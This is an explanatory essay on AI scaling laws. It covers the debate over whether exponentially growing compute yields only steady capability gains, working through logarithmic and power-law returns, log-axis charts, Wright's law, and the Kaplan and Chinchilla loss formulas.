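# Exponentially rising inputs behind steady gains in AI capability

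## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence has improved since about 2020 largely because companies have put more and more computation into it. On many measures it has improved by about the same amount each year, while the computation behind it has grown four- or fivefold annually. Some researchers see this as severe inefficiency and expect progress to slow once the inputs can no longer multiply. Others think the gains justify the added computation and will continue to do so for some time. Both groups accept much the same relationship between computation and capability, so they mostly disagree about what follows from it.

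### Compute, loss and benchmarks

The argument mainly concerns large language models, programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them on a huge body of text to improve the model's predictions. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). It is used once per model. *Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers a question or does a task, and it grows when the model works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

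Researchers use two kinds of measure for how good a model is. *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Researchers can measure it precisely, but chatbot users don't perceive it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises. Its score is usually the percentage the model gets right, which is closer to what users care about. *Capability* is a looser term for what a model can do in general, and loss and benchmark scores are both imperfect evidence of it.

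A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates one of these measures to the inputs, which the magazine Asterisk lists as training data, model parameters and compute. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well a larger model will perform before they train it.

The curves for language models show *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. Learning the words of a foreign language works the same way. In English, very roughly, the ten most common words make up a quarter of any long text, the next ninety make up another quarter, and the nine hundred after that make up another quarter.

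Vocabulary over that range gives *logarithmic returns*, meaning that output rises by the same amount each time the input grows by the same factor. With *P* for performance and *C* for compute, the formula is

*P* = *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *C*

where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the data, and *b* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Solving for *C* gives *C* = 10^((*P* − *a*)/*b*), so equal steps in performance require exponentially growing compute. Loss follows a somewhat different curve, close to a *power law*, in which multiplying the compute by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. That too can mean steeply diminishing returns if the factor is close to one.

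Both sides cite examples of the logarithmic pattern, some real and some invented. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%, and concluded that returns were sharply diminishing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, used illustrative figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) to explain why companies invest so heavily: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

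### How fast the inputs have grown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has argued the critics' case at length, beginning with *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Ord compares three of OpenAI's language models. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each brought a noticeable leap in capability.

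In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and their estimated training compute, measured how fast that compute was growing for all notable models, the ten largest at any time, language models alone, and each leading company separately. It settled on growth of 4 to 5 times a year. As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3 in May 2020 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The largest model by then would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if compute grew 4 times a year, or 3 × 10²⁵ if it grew 5 times a year. GPT-4's estimated compute falls between the two.

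The latest figure is at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020 (90% interval: 4 to 6), or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 25 times the compute used for GPT-4. Training costs have grown more slowly than compute, by about 3.5 times a year, because chips have become cheaper for the work they do. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year.

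Capability, by contrast, has risen in a straight line on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. For models without such reasoning, the rise is 6 points a year. The faster rise comes with greater inputs, since reasoning models also use more inference compute, which the training figures leave out.

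### The critics' argument

Set out in full, the case for a slowdown has five premises.

1. Each equal gain in capability takes a multiplied input.
2. The scale on which the gains are equal is the one that matters.
3. The gains are not worth enough to pay for the next multiplication.
4. Efficiency gains cannot take over from added resources.
5. Inputs cannot keep multiplying.

So progress must slow.

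The conclusion depends mostly on premises 1, 4 and 5. If every step requires multiplying the inputs, that multiplication ends, and nothing replaces it, then the steps get rarer. The claim that the gains do not pay gives one reason the multiplication might end, which is that investors may stop before engineers have to. The claim about the scale is needed because progress could slow in benchmark points without slowing in anything people want. For example, a language learner has to know nearly all the words in a contract to follow it, and three quarters is not enough. The last few thousand words add little coverage for the study they take, but they let the learner understand contracts.

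Ord mostly attacks the first point. Computer scientists generally take exponential resource use for linear gains as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least intractable by the method in use. Ord notes that this pattern is typical of brute-force programs, which try every possible solution in turn. In other activities, people would hope for a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources. *The Scaling Paradox* grants that quadrupling a company's infrastructure every year is an amazing feat of logistics, but Ord counts that growth as an input to AI progress. On this view, AI progress is impressive over time but unimpressive relative to the resources used, and the smoothness of the scaling laws amounts to "proof of poor but predictable scaling".

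Ord's treatment of efficiency is less convincing as support for a slowdown. Using Epoch AI's estimates at the time, Ord takes compute to grow 4 times a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, that makes *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grow 12 times a year. Ord objects that the algorithms only lower the constant in front of the curve and leave its shape alone: if quality required exponentially more compute last year, it still does. That is right about the shape. But a constant that falls threefold every year, year after year, is itself a source of steady progress. Put growth factors *g* for compute and *h* for efficiency into the logarithmic formula and the yearly gain comes to

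*b* · (log₁₀ *g* + log₁₀ *h*)

With Amodei's illustrative 20 points per tenfold increase, *g* = 4 and *h* = 3 give about 22 points a year. If compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the gain would be about 10 points a year, less than half as much. A critic who predicts a larger slowdown has to show that efficiency gains will also run out, or that they depend on growing compute.

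Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, starts from the same curve and argues that progress continues only if efficiency keeps doubling. Lu argues that the compute in a scaling law is best understood as a count of logical operations, whatever machine performs them. The practical burden therefore depends on how efficiently hardware and software perform those operations, and diminishing returns appear as a rise in that burden. Lu compares this repeated doubling to Moore's law, the long-standing expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double every couple of years, which guided an industry's efforts although it was never a theorem.

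Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, makes a stronger version of the argument. In the December 2025 blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers accepts the scaling laws and agrees that more scaling will improve models, but argues that "linear progress needs exponential resources" in every field of research. Dettmers argues that for years improving chips provided the exponential growth in resources, so developers' costs rose only roughly linearly. Dettmers thinks chips have now stopped improving in any way that matters, for physical reasons, and predicted in the post that scaling had one or perhaps two years left.

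Ord's forecast is milder than that, and milder than the five premises together suggest. Ord does not really hold the third premise, because the original essay concedes that the financial returns to better AI may grow much faster than the technical scores, possibly fast enough to give increasing returns on each dollar. A year and several essays later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord argued that gains from added compute are "naturally time-limited" because their inputs cannot grow exponentially forever. Ord expected that the boost compute has given AI progress since 2020 would probably halve, with appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. Ord also allowed that new ways of using compute might keep arriving as old ones run out, so that the long-run trend is a stack of S-curves (each rising steeply and then flattening), as happened with Moore's law. In a July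 2026 podcast interview, Ord still thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could easily be more than a decade away (Wiblin, 2026).

### The defenders' case

Defenders accept the curve. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made it the first of three claims about the economics of AI in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025, a month after Ord's essay. Altman wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. This is not strictly a measurement, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord could have made the same statement as a criticism, but Altman took it as good news because it means a company can spend arbitrary amounts and get continuous, predictable gains. According to Altman, the value of those gains also rises far faster than the gains themselves,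 so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

Amodei's defence also depends on what the gains are worth. Amodei suggests that another factor of ten in spending may be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and that of someone with a PhD. If so, a 20-point gain on a coding test would be a poor guide to its importance. In *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong imagines a single $100,000 query solving an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. The thousandfold increase in cost might then be cheap, even if the benchmark curve looks flat. The contributor was unsure whether the world is like that, and thought Ord was probably right about everyday, widespread use.

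Amodei says developers regularly find efficiency improvements that act as a multiplier on compute, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. A doubling would cut the cost of the $10 million model in the earlier illustration to $5 million, but companies still spend the full $10 million because they would rather have a better model. New kinds of training also help, because the early gains from each require little spending. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that developers were only beginning to scale up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

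None of this shows that the inputs can keep multiplying. Amodei mentions the limit in passing when he says that a company moves along the curve as fast as its financial resources allow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) points out that the top developers have been able to expand faster than the world's total stock of AI computing power because others hold much of that stock, which leaves some room to keep doing so. Within a few years the top developers may hold a much larger share, and after that their growth would depend more directly on how fast the world can produce chips.

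## What a logarithmic axis shows and what it hides

Much of the evidence about returns to compute comes from charts, and the same results can look good or bad depending on the axes. On an ordinary linear axis, each equal step adds the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4), while on a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000).

### The same four results on three charts

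Suppose a company trains four models, which cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units and score 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a benchmark. On a chart ten centimetres wide with two linear axes, the three cheaper models sit in the leftmost centimetre, where the score climbs steeply from 20 to 40. The last ten points are spread over the other nine centimetres, so progress seems to have nearly stopped.

If the company plots the four points on a *log-x chart*, which has a logarithmic cost axis and a linear score axis, they form a straight line. Returns look steady, although each extra unit of cost raises the score by a tenth as much as in the step before.

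| Rise in score | Added cost | Points per added unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 30 to 40 | 90 | 0.11 |
| 40 to 50 | 900 | 0.011 |

The company could also leave cost off the chart and plot the score against the date. If its spending grows tenfold every year, the score rises by 10 points every year, and the line is straight again. Both axes are now linear, so even a reader who checks for logarithmic axes can't tell from the chart that the cost is rising so fast.

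### How exponential spending becomes steady progress

The straight line over time follows from the logarithmic formula, *P* = *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *C*. Suppose compute starts at *C*₀ and grows by a factor *g* each year, so that after *t* years *C* = *C*₀ · *g*ᵗ. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which gives log₁₀ *C* = log₁₀ *C*₀ + *t* · log₁₀ *g*. Putting that into the formula gives

*P* = (*a* + *b* · log₁₀ *C*₀) + (*b* · log₁₀ *g*) · *t*

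The first bracket is a constant, so performance rises by *b* · log₁₀ *g* every year. The invented company has *b* = 10 and *g* = 10, so it gains 10 points a year. If its compute grew fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models, it would gain 7 points a year. With growth of 50% a year, which would count as a boom in most industries, it would gain 1.8 points, about a quarter as much. If the company instead added 1,000 units each year after its fourth model, its next three gains would be 3.0, 1.8 and 1.2 points.

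*The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), written by Owen Cotton-Barratt for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derives the same result for research fields in general. Cotton-Barratt used it to estimate what extra resources achieve from a trend over time. If spending on medical research grows 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% increase in resources adds about 0.6 months. Cotton-Barratt notes that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reasoned in the opposite direction in 1978. He observed that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and inferred that the returns must be logarithmic.

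That inference is weaker than the derivation, because any other factor that improves steadily over time would also produce a straight line. In AI, better algorithms raise scores alongside added compute, so a chart of score against time combines both effects. To find *b*, researchers need results from models that use the same method but different amounts of compute.

### Ord's criticism of log-x charts

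Logarithmic axes are far more familiar on the vertical side of a chart, where they have the opposite effect. A typical chart of Moore's law runs from 1,000 transistors on a chip in about 1970 to 50 billion in 2020. Those roughly 26 doublings make a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis, but on a linear one the first forty years would lie almost flat along the bottom. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), another essay for Forethought, Ord writes that a logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential progress look merely respectable, while disappointing returns look like steady progress when the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

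The chart that prompted the essay came from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. One panel shows o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, against training compute. The other shows accuracy against the compute o1 used while answering. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, and OpenAI writes in the caption that performance "smoothly improves". But both compute axes are logarithmic and neither has numbers, so readers can't tell how much compute any point represents. It can also be unclear what such an axis measures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had to argue from the plausibility of the results that the axis on a similar OpenAI chart did not mean total training compute.

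Ord calls an exponential increase in costs "the characteristic signature of brute force". *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why brute force has this signature. Suppose a program makes *n* attempts at a problem and can always pick out the best. The tallest of 10 random people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean height, the tallest of 100 about 2.5, and the tallest of 1,000 about 3.2. Similarly, each tenfold increase in attempts improves the best one by roughly the same amount, though the gains slowly shrink. The essay proves that the expected quality of the best attempt can grow no faster than log *n*, unless outstanding attempts are much more common than they would be on a bell curve.

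The work of searching through plans grows in a similar way. If every decision offers ten options, looking one decision further ahead multiplies the work by ten. If each extra step improves the plan by the same amount, the plan's quality rises with the logarithm of the work. The essay leaves open whether each step does, and this may vary by task.

Brute force would produce a straight line on a log-x chart, but so can other methods. Ord accepts this, since even refined methods sometimes need exponentially rising inputs. When researchers ran language models repeatedly on the same problems, the success rate also rose in a nearly straight line on such a chart between about 20% and 80%, so we cannot tell from the shape of o1's curve whether it did more than guess repeatedly. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

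Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a different problem, with charts that have two logarithmic axes, such as OpenAI's 2020 charts of loss against compute, data and model size. Any power law is a straight line on such a chart, whether the returns are good or poor. The plotting software had also clipped and stretched the axes so that each line ran from one corner to the opposite corner, so the slope conveyed no information. Readers can see only from the numbers along the axes that, on the compute chart, a millionfold increase in compute halves the loss.

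### What would count as an improvement

A high score may come just from running an old method with more compute, so Ord proposes comparing whole curves. A new model's curve can differ from an old one's in three ways.

A model's curve can lie further to the left because the model reaches each score at a lower cost. If the invented company made everything ten times cheaper, its models would score 30, 40, 50 and 60 at the original four costs. When the curve is a straight line, this is the same as moving it up by 10 points. Ord prefers to describe the change as a saving, because a multiple of cost has a clearer meaning than a number of points. As with better algorithms, Ord does not rate such savings highly, because steady gains in score still require exponentially rising costs.

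On a steeper curve, the same gain in score requires a smaller increase in cost. If *b* doubled from 10 to 20, the four models would score 20, 40, 60 and 80, and getting from 20 to 50 would take about 32 times the cost instead of 1,000 times. Ord's example of a way to steepen the curve is alpha-beta pruning, a technique from chess programs. A basic program examines every possible sequence of moves. With 30 options at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move the program has already examined. At its best, this cuts the count to under 2,000, roughly twice the square root of the original. The number of positions still grows exponentially, but the exponent is half as large, so the program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

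A new method can also raise the score at which the curve levels off. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, and some methods stop improving well before that. If an old method never gets past 40% and a new one reaches 80%, the new one solves problems that the old one could not have solved at any level of spending.

These tests work only if developers run old and new models over an overlapping range of costs. Ord could not apply them properly to o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, because its published scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles came at far higher costs than o1's. Ord also wants such charts to include a curve for brute force and one for people. A 2024 chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, included a human curve. It showed that people's scores on machine-learning research tasks rose more steeply with extra time than the scores of the models then available.

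### The case for a logarithmic axis

A logarithmic compute axis is still a legitimate choice. On a linear axis ten centimetres long that ended at GPT-4's training compute, GPT-3 would be 1.5 millimetres from the left edge and GPT-2 a fiftieth of a millimetre from it. They would be too close together for a reader to see what the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 achieved. A developer deciding whether to double a training budget also wants to know how much past doublings improved capability, which is the slope of the line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

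*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls log compute "the most natural scale". As effective compute grows, a model's success rate on a typical benchmark follows an S-curve, and the post estimates that going from 10% to 90% usually takes about 3 to 100 times as much compute. On a logarithmic axis, these curves are symmetrical and about equally wide for both old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones. On a linear axis, they would be lopsided, and the curves for harder benchmarks would be wider in proportion to the compute required.

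One reader of the post objected that benchmark designers make tests hard enough that models don't reach the top too soon, and don't release tests that models have already mastered. The curves might then look much the same however fast AI was improving. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark points as units of intelligence, which the post later does by converting factors of ten into IQ points. It is a weaker argument against using a logarithmic axis for compute, which the range of the inputs justifies anyway.

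However, readers do misread these axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey of professional ecologists in the United States in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes and 93% correctly interpreted linear graphs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* found that members of the public understood linear graphs better than logarithmic ones and made better predictions from them. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people described data more accurately from a linear scale but predicted growth better from a logarithmic one. About 40% of those who saw the linear version chose wrongly when comparing how two curves would grow. These experiments mostly concern growth on the vertical axis, so they support Ord's worry about log-x charts only indirectly.

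### Moore's law as a log-x chart

Moore's law can itself be redrawn with a logarithmic input axis. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from a study of aircraft manufacture, that the cost of making a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This is Wright's law, or the experience curve. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write it as

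*y* = *y*₀ + *ωx*

where *y* is the logarithm of the cost per unit, *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production, and *ω* is a negative number that measures how fast costs fall. If cumulative production grows exponentially, *x* rises by a fixed amount *r* each year, and *y* changes by *ωr*. The cost then falls by a constant percentage every year, which is Moore's law in its general form. The algebra is the same as for AI scores: exponentially growing inputs go in, and a straight line over time comes out.

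*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Lafond and colleagues, using data on 51 products, found that Wright's law did about as well as a simple trend over time, because cumulative production of many products grows exponentially. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether production causes costs to fall. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, and some technologies have improved greatly with little accumulated production experience.

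A technology can succeed even if charting its progress requires a logarithmic input axis. If a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, halving the cost takes about 8.6 times as much cumulative production, and each further halving takes another factor of 8.6. Reaching a sixteenth of the original cost takes about 5,500 times as much, yet few people would call a product that had become sixteen times cheaper a failure.

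When a reader of the log-x essay raised this comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord replied that it was interesting but that Wright's law is "still a power law rather than logarithmic returns". In the Wright's law example above, the same money buys 2.1 times as much after a tenfold increase in production, 4.4 times as much after a hundredfold increase and 9.2 times as much after a thousandfold increase. Over the same range, the invented benchmark score rises only from 20 to 50, a factor of 2.5.

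But whether returns count as logarithmic depends on what one measures. Cotton-Barratt explains experience curves by supposing that breakthroughs arrive logarithmically, as in other research, and that their effects multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. The number of breakthroughs then shows logarithmic returns while the cost follows a power law. A benchmark score could be more like the number of breakthroughs than the cost. If every 10 points doubled a model's usefulness, the usefulness of the invented company's models would grow as *C* to the power 0.30, almost the same as the 0.32 in the production example. Ord's distinction holds only if a benchmark point is worth about the same at a score of 50 as at 20.

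The two cases also differ in who pays for the input. Under Wright's law, the growing input is goods that customers have bought, so a manufacturer earns revenue while gaining experience. An AI developer must pay for a training run before anyone can buy access to the model, and each run costs several times as much as the one before.

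## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

Researchers have measured the returns to training compute most precisely for loss, a measure of prediction error. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means this probability is typically about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. Even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next.

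### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper mostly from OpenAI with Amodei among its authors, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the amount ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss on text held back from training fell as a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in compute, so long as neither of the other two was holding the model back. For compute, the law is

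*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. The exponents for parameters and data are 0.076 and 0.095, so when only one of them is scarce, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the data.

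The line stayed straight while compute grew about 100-million-fold. Ord thinks this impressed people at OpenAI, despite the shallow slope, because they saw how much more could be spent on compute. An academic computer scientist would have ruled out an experiment larger than any department had ever run, but a company could afford one.

Under the formula, the loss would approach zero with unlimited compute. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

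### The Chinchilla law

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had recommended using most of it for size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this recommendation partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower the rate gradually over a run, and a model does best if it is low by the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and judged short training by results taken partway through long runs, when the rate was still high, which made short training look worse than it was.

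Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

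They also fitted a formula to the final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that an ideal predictor of the same text would still have. The term *A*/*N*^*α* is the loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the loss from limited training. The constants *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. The loss above *E* is the *reducible loss*, the part that a better model could remove.

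To find how reducible loss depends on compute, we need the best split between *N* and *D*. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% less data. This lowers the size term by *α*% and raises the data term by *β*%. At the best split the two effects cancel:

*α* · *A*/*N*^*α* = *β* · *B*/*D*^*β*

The two terms therefore have to shrink together as compute grows. That happens when *N* grows as *C*^(*β*/(*α*+*β*)) and *D* as *C*^(*α*/(*α*+*β*)). Putting either into its own term gives

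*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−*γ*), with *γ* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*)

With the published exponents, *γ* is about 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/*γ*), or about 91, times the compute. The unrounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give 88 times. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) gives a similar figure of roughly 90 times.

The figure is probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in the paper by converting each dot's colour back into a loss. The published formula fitted these points badly and implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. One of the original authors confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program stopping too early. The new fit has *α* = 0.3478, *β* = 0.3658 and *E* = 1.82, and is consistent with the ratio of 20. These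 exponents give *γ* = 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. Each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02. Raising both by that much would change the multiple to 40, and lowering both would change it to 62.

### Ord's twentieth power

Ord's case that scaling is "shockingly unimpressive" rests largely on the 2020 law. In *The Scaling Paradox*, the Forethought essay, Ord defines accuracy as 1/*L*, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Turning the law around then gives

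*C* = *k* · *a*²⁰

where *a* is accuracy and *k* is a constant. The data required grows as about the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as about the 13th. Ord accepts that this is better than exponential growth. Computer scientists often count a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3.

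The arithmetic is right, but it counts the floor as error. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the Chinchilla law that depends on compute alone:

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 · *C*^(−0.155)

Under this formula, loss can't fall below 1.7, so no amount of compute can halve a loss that is already under 3.4. A well-balanced model reaches 3.4 with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and GPT-2 used thousands of times more than that.

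The floor may also explain much of the 2020 exponent. At 10²⁰ FLOP, which the larger runs of Kaplan and colleagues reached, the formula gives a total loss of 2.55, of which 0.85 is reducible. Only that third shrinks, so the total falls as if its exponent were a third of 0.155, or 0.052. This is close to the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, although they used different text, and losses on different texts are not comparable.

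At 10²⁵ FLOP, total loss is 1.84, of which 0.14 is reducible. Total loss falls with an exponent of only 0.012 at that point, so by Ord's definition the compute required is growing as the 83rd power of accuracy. That power rises without limit as a model approaches perfect prediction, which makes total loss a poor basis for judging returns. A floor also bends the curve of total loss on a chart with two logarithmic axes, even if the reducible part follows a power law exactly. Ord remarks that the Chinchilla results look worse than a power law because their curve bends in this way.

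If we instead define accuracy as 1 divided by the reducible loss, the power drops from 20 to about 6. The last column below assumes that compute keeps growing fivefold a year and that methods do not improve.

| Law | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the loss | Power of accuracy | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, total loss | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times | 20 | 8.6 |
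| Hoffmann and colleagues, reducible loss | 0.155 | 88 times | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, reducible loss | 0.178 | 49 times | 5.6 | 2.4 |

A sixth power is still steep by the standards of computer science. But the industry has already increased compute by a factor of 49 or 88 more than once, while a millionfold increase is close to the limit of what anyone could do twice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Ord said that it takes a million times the compute to halve "this error that's remaining". That wording fits reducible loss, for which the figure is more than 10,000 times too high. Ord also said that the loss had not changed much from one GPT model to the next. By the Chinchilla law, the 70-fold increase in compute from each model to the next cuts the reducible loss roughly in half, if nothing else changes.

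Taking the reciprocal is also only one way to turn loss into a measure of quality. Researchers often report *perplexity*, *e*^*L*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In Ord's example, a millionfold increase in compute reduces loss from 6 to 3, which reduces perplexity from about 400 to 20. Ord granted in the interview that loss may be a bad measure of what matters. How loss relates to benchmark scores and to the length of tasks a model can do is a separate question.

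Counting only reducible loss also has a weakness, because nobody can observe the floor. Researchers infer it from how the curve bends, and a higher floor with a steeper exponent can fit the data about as well as a lower floor with a shallower one. For a model with a total loss of 2.0, the reducible loss is 0.31 with the original Chinchilla floor and 0.18 with the re-estimated floor. Under the re-estimate, each halving therefore takes less compute, but there is less loss to halve. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate law for each of five optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The fitted floors ranged from 1.80 to 2.11, although the floor should depend only on the text.

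### Power laws and logarithmic returns

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fixed percentage under a power law and by a fixed amount under logarithmic returns. When the power law's exponent is small, the two are hard to tell apart at first. In the table, both start at a loss of 1 and fall by the same amount over the first tenfold increase.

| Compute | Power law, exponent 0.050 | Logarithmic returns |
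|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.02 |

After a hundredfold increase in compute, the power law and the logarithmic line differ by about 0.01, which measurement noise could easily hide. After a billionfold increase the difference is very large, and one more factor of ten would take the logarithmic line below zero, which is impossible for a loss. The two look alike at first because *C*^(−*γ*) = *e*^(−*γ* ln *C*), which is close to 1 − *γ* ln *C*, a straight line in the logarithm of compute, when *γ* ln *C* is small. How straight the curve looks therefore depends on the exponent multiplied by the number of tenfold steps. A law with an exponent of 0.155 looks about as straight over one tenfold step as a law with an exponent of 0.050 does over three. Over three steps, the law with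 the larger exponent bends visibly, falling from 1.00 to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34.

As with Wright's law, how quickly returns diminish depends on how progress is measured. In points of loss, returns are worse than logarithmic, since each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller reduction than the one before. By the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, going from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP lowers loss by 0.43 points, and going from 10²² to 10²⁴ lowers it by 0.21. Measured by how many times the reducible loss has halved, returns are exactly logarithmic. If usefulness is proportional to 1 divided by the reducible loss, it grows as a power law in compute and has no ceiling.

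### Why loss follows a power law

The most common explanation is that a few patterns in text are very frequent and a great many are rare. Training text may mention the capital of France thousands of times and the capital of a small province perhaps twice. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, and that it learns the most frequently used pieces first. In their model, if the frequencies follow a power law, the loss also falls as a power law as the network learns more pieces.

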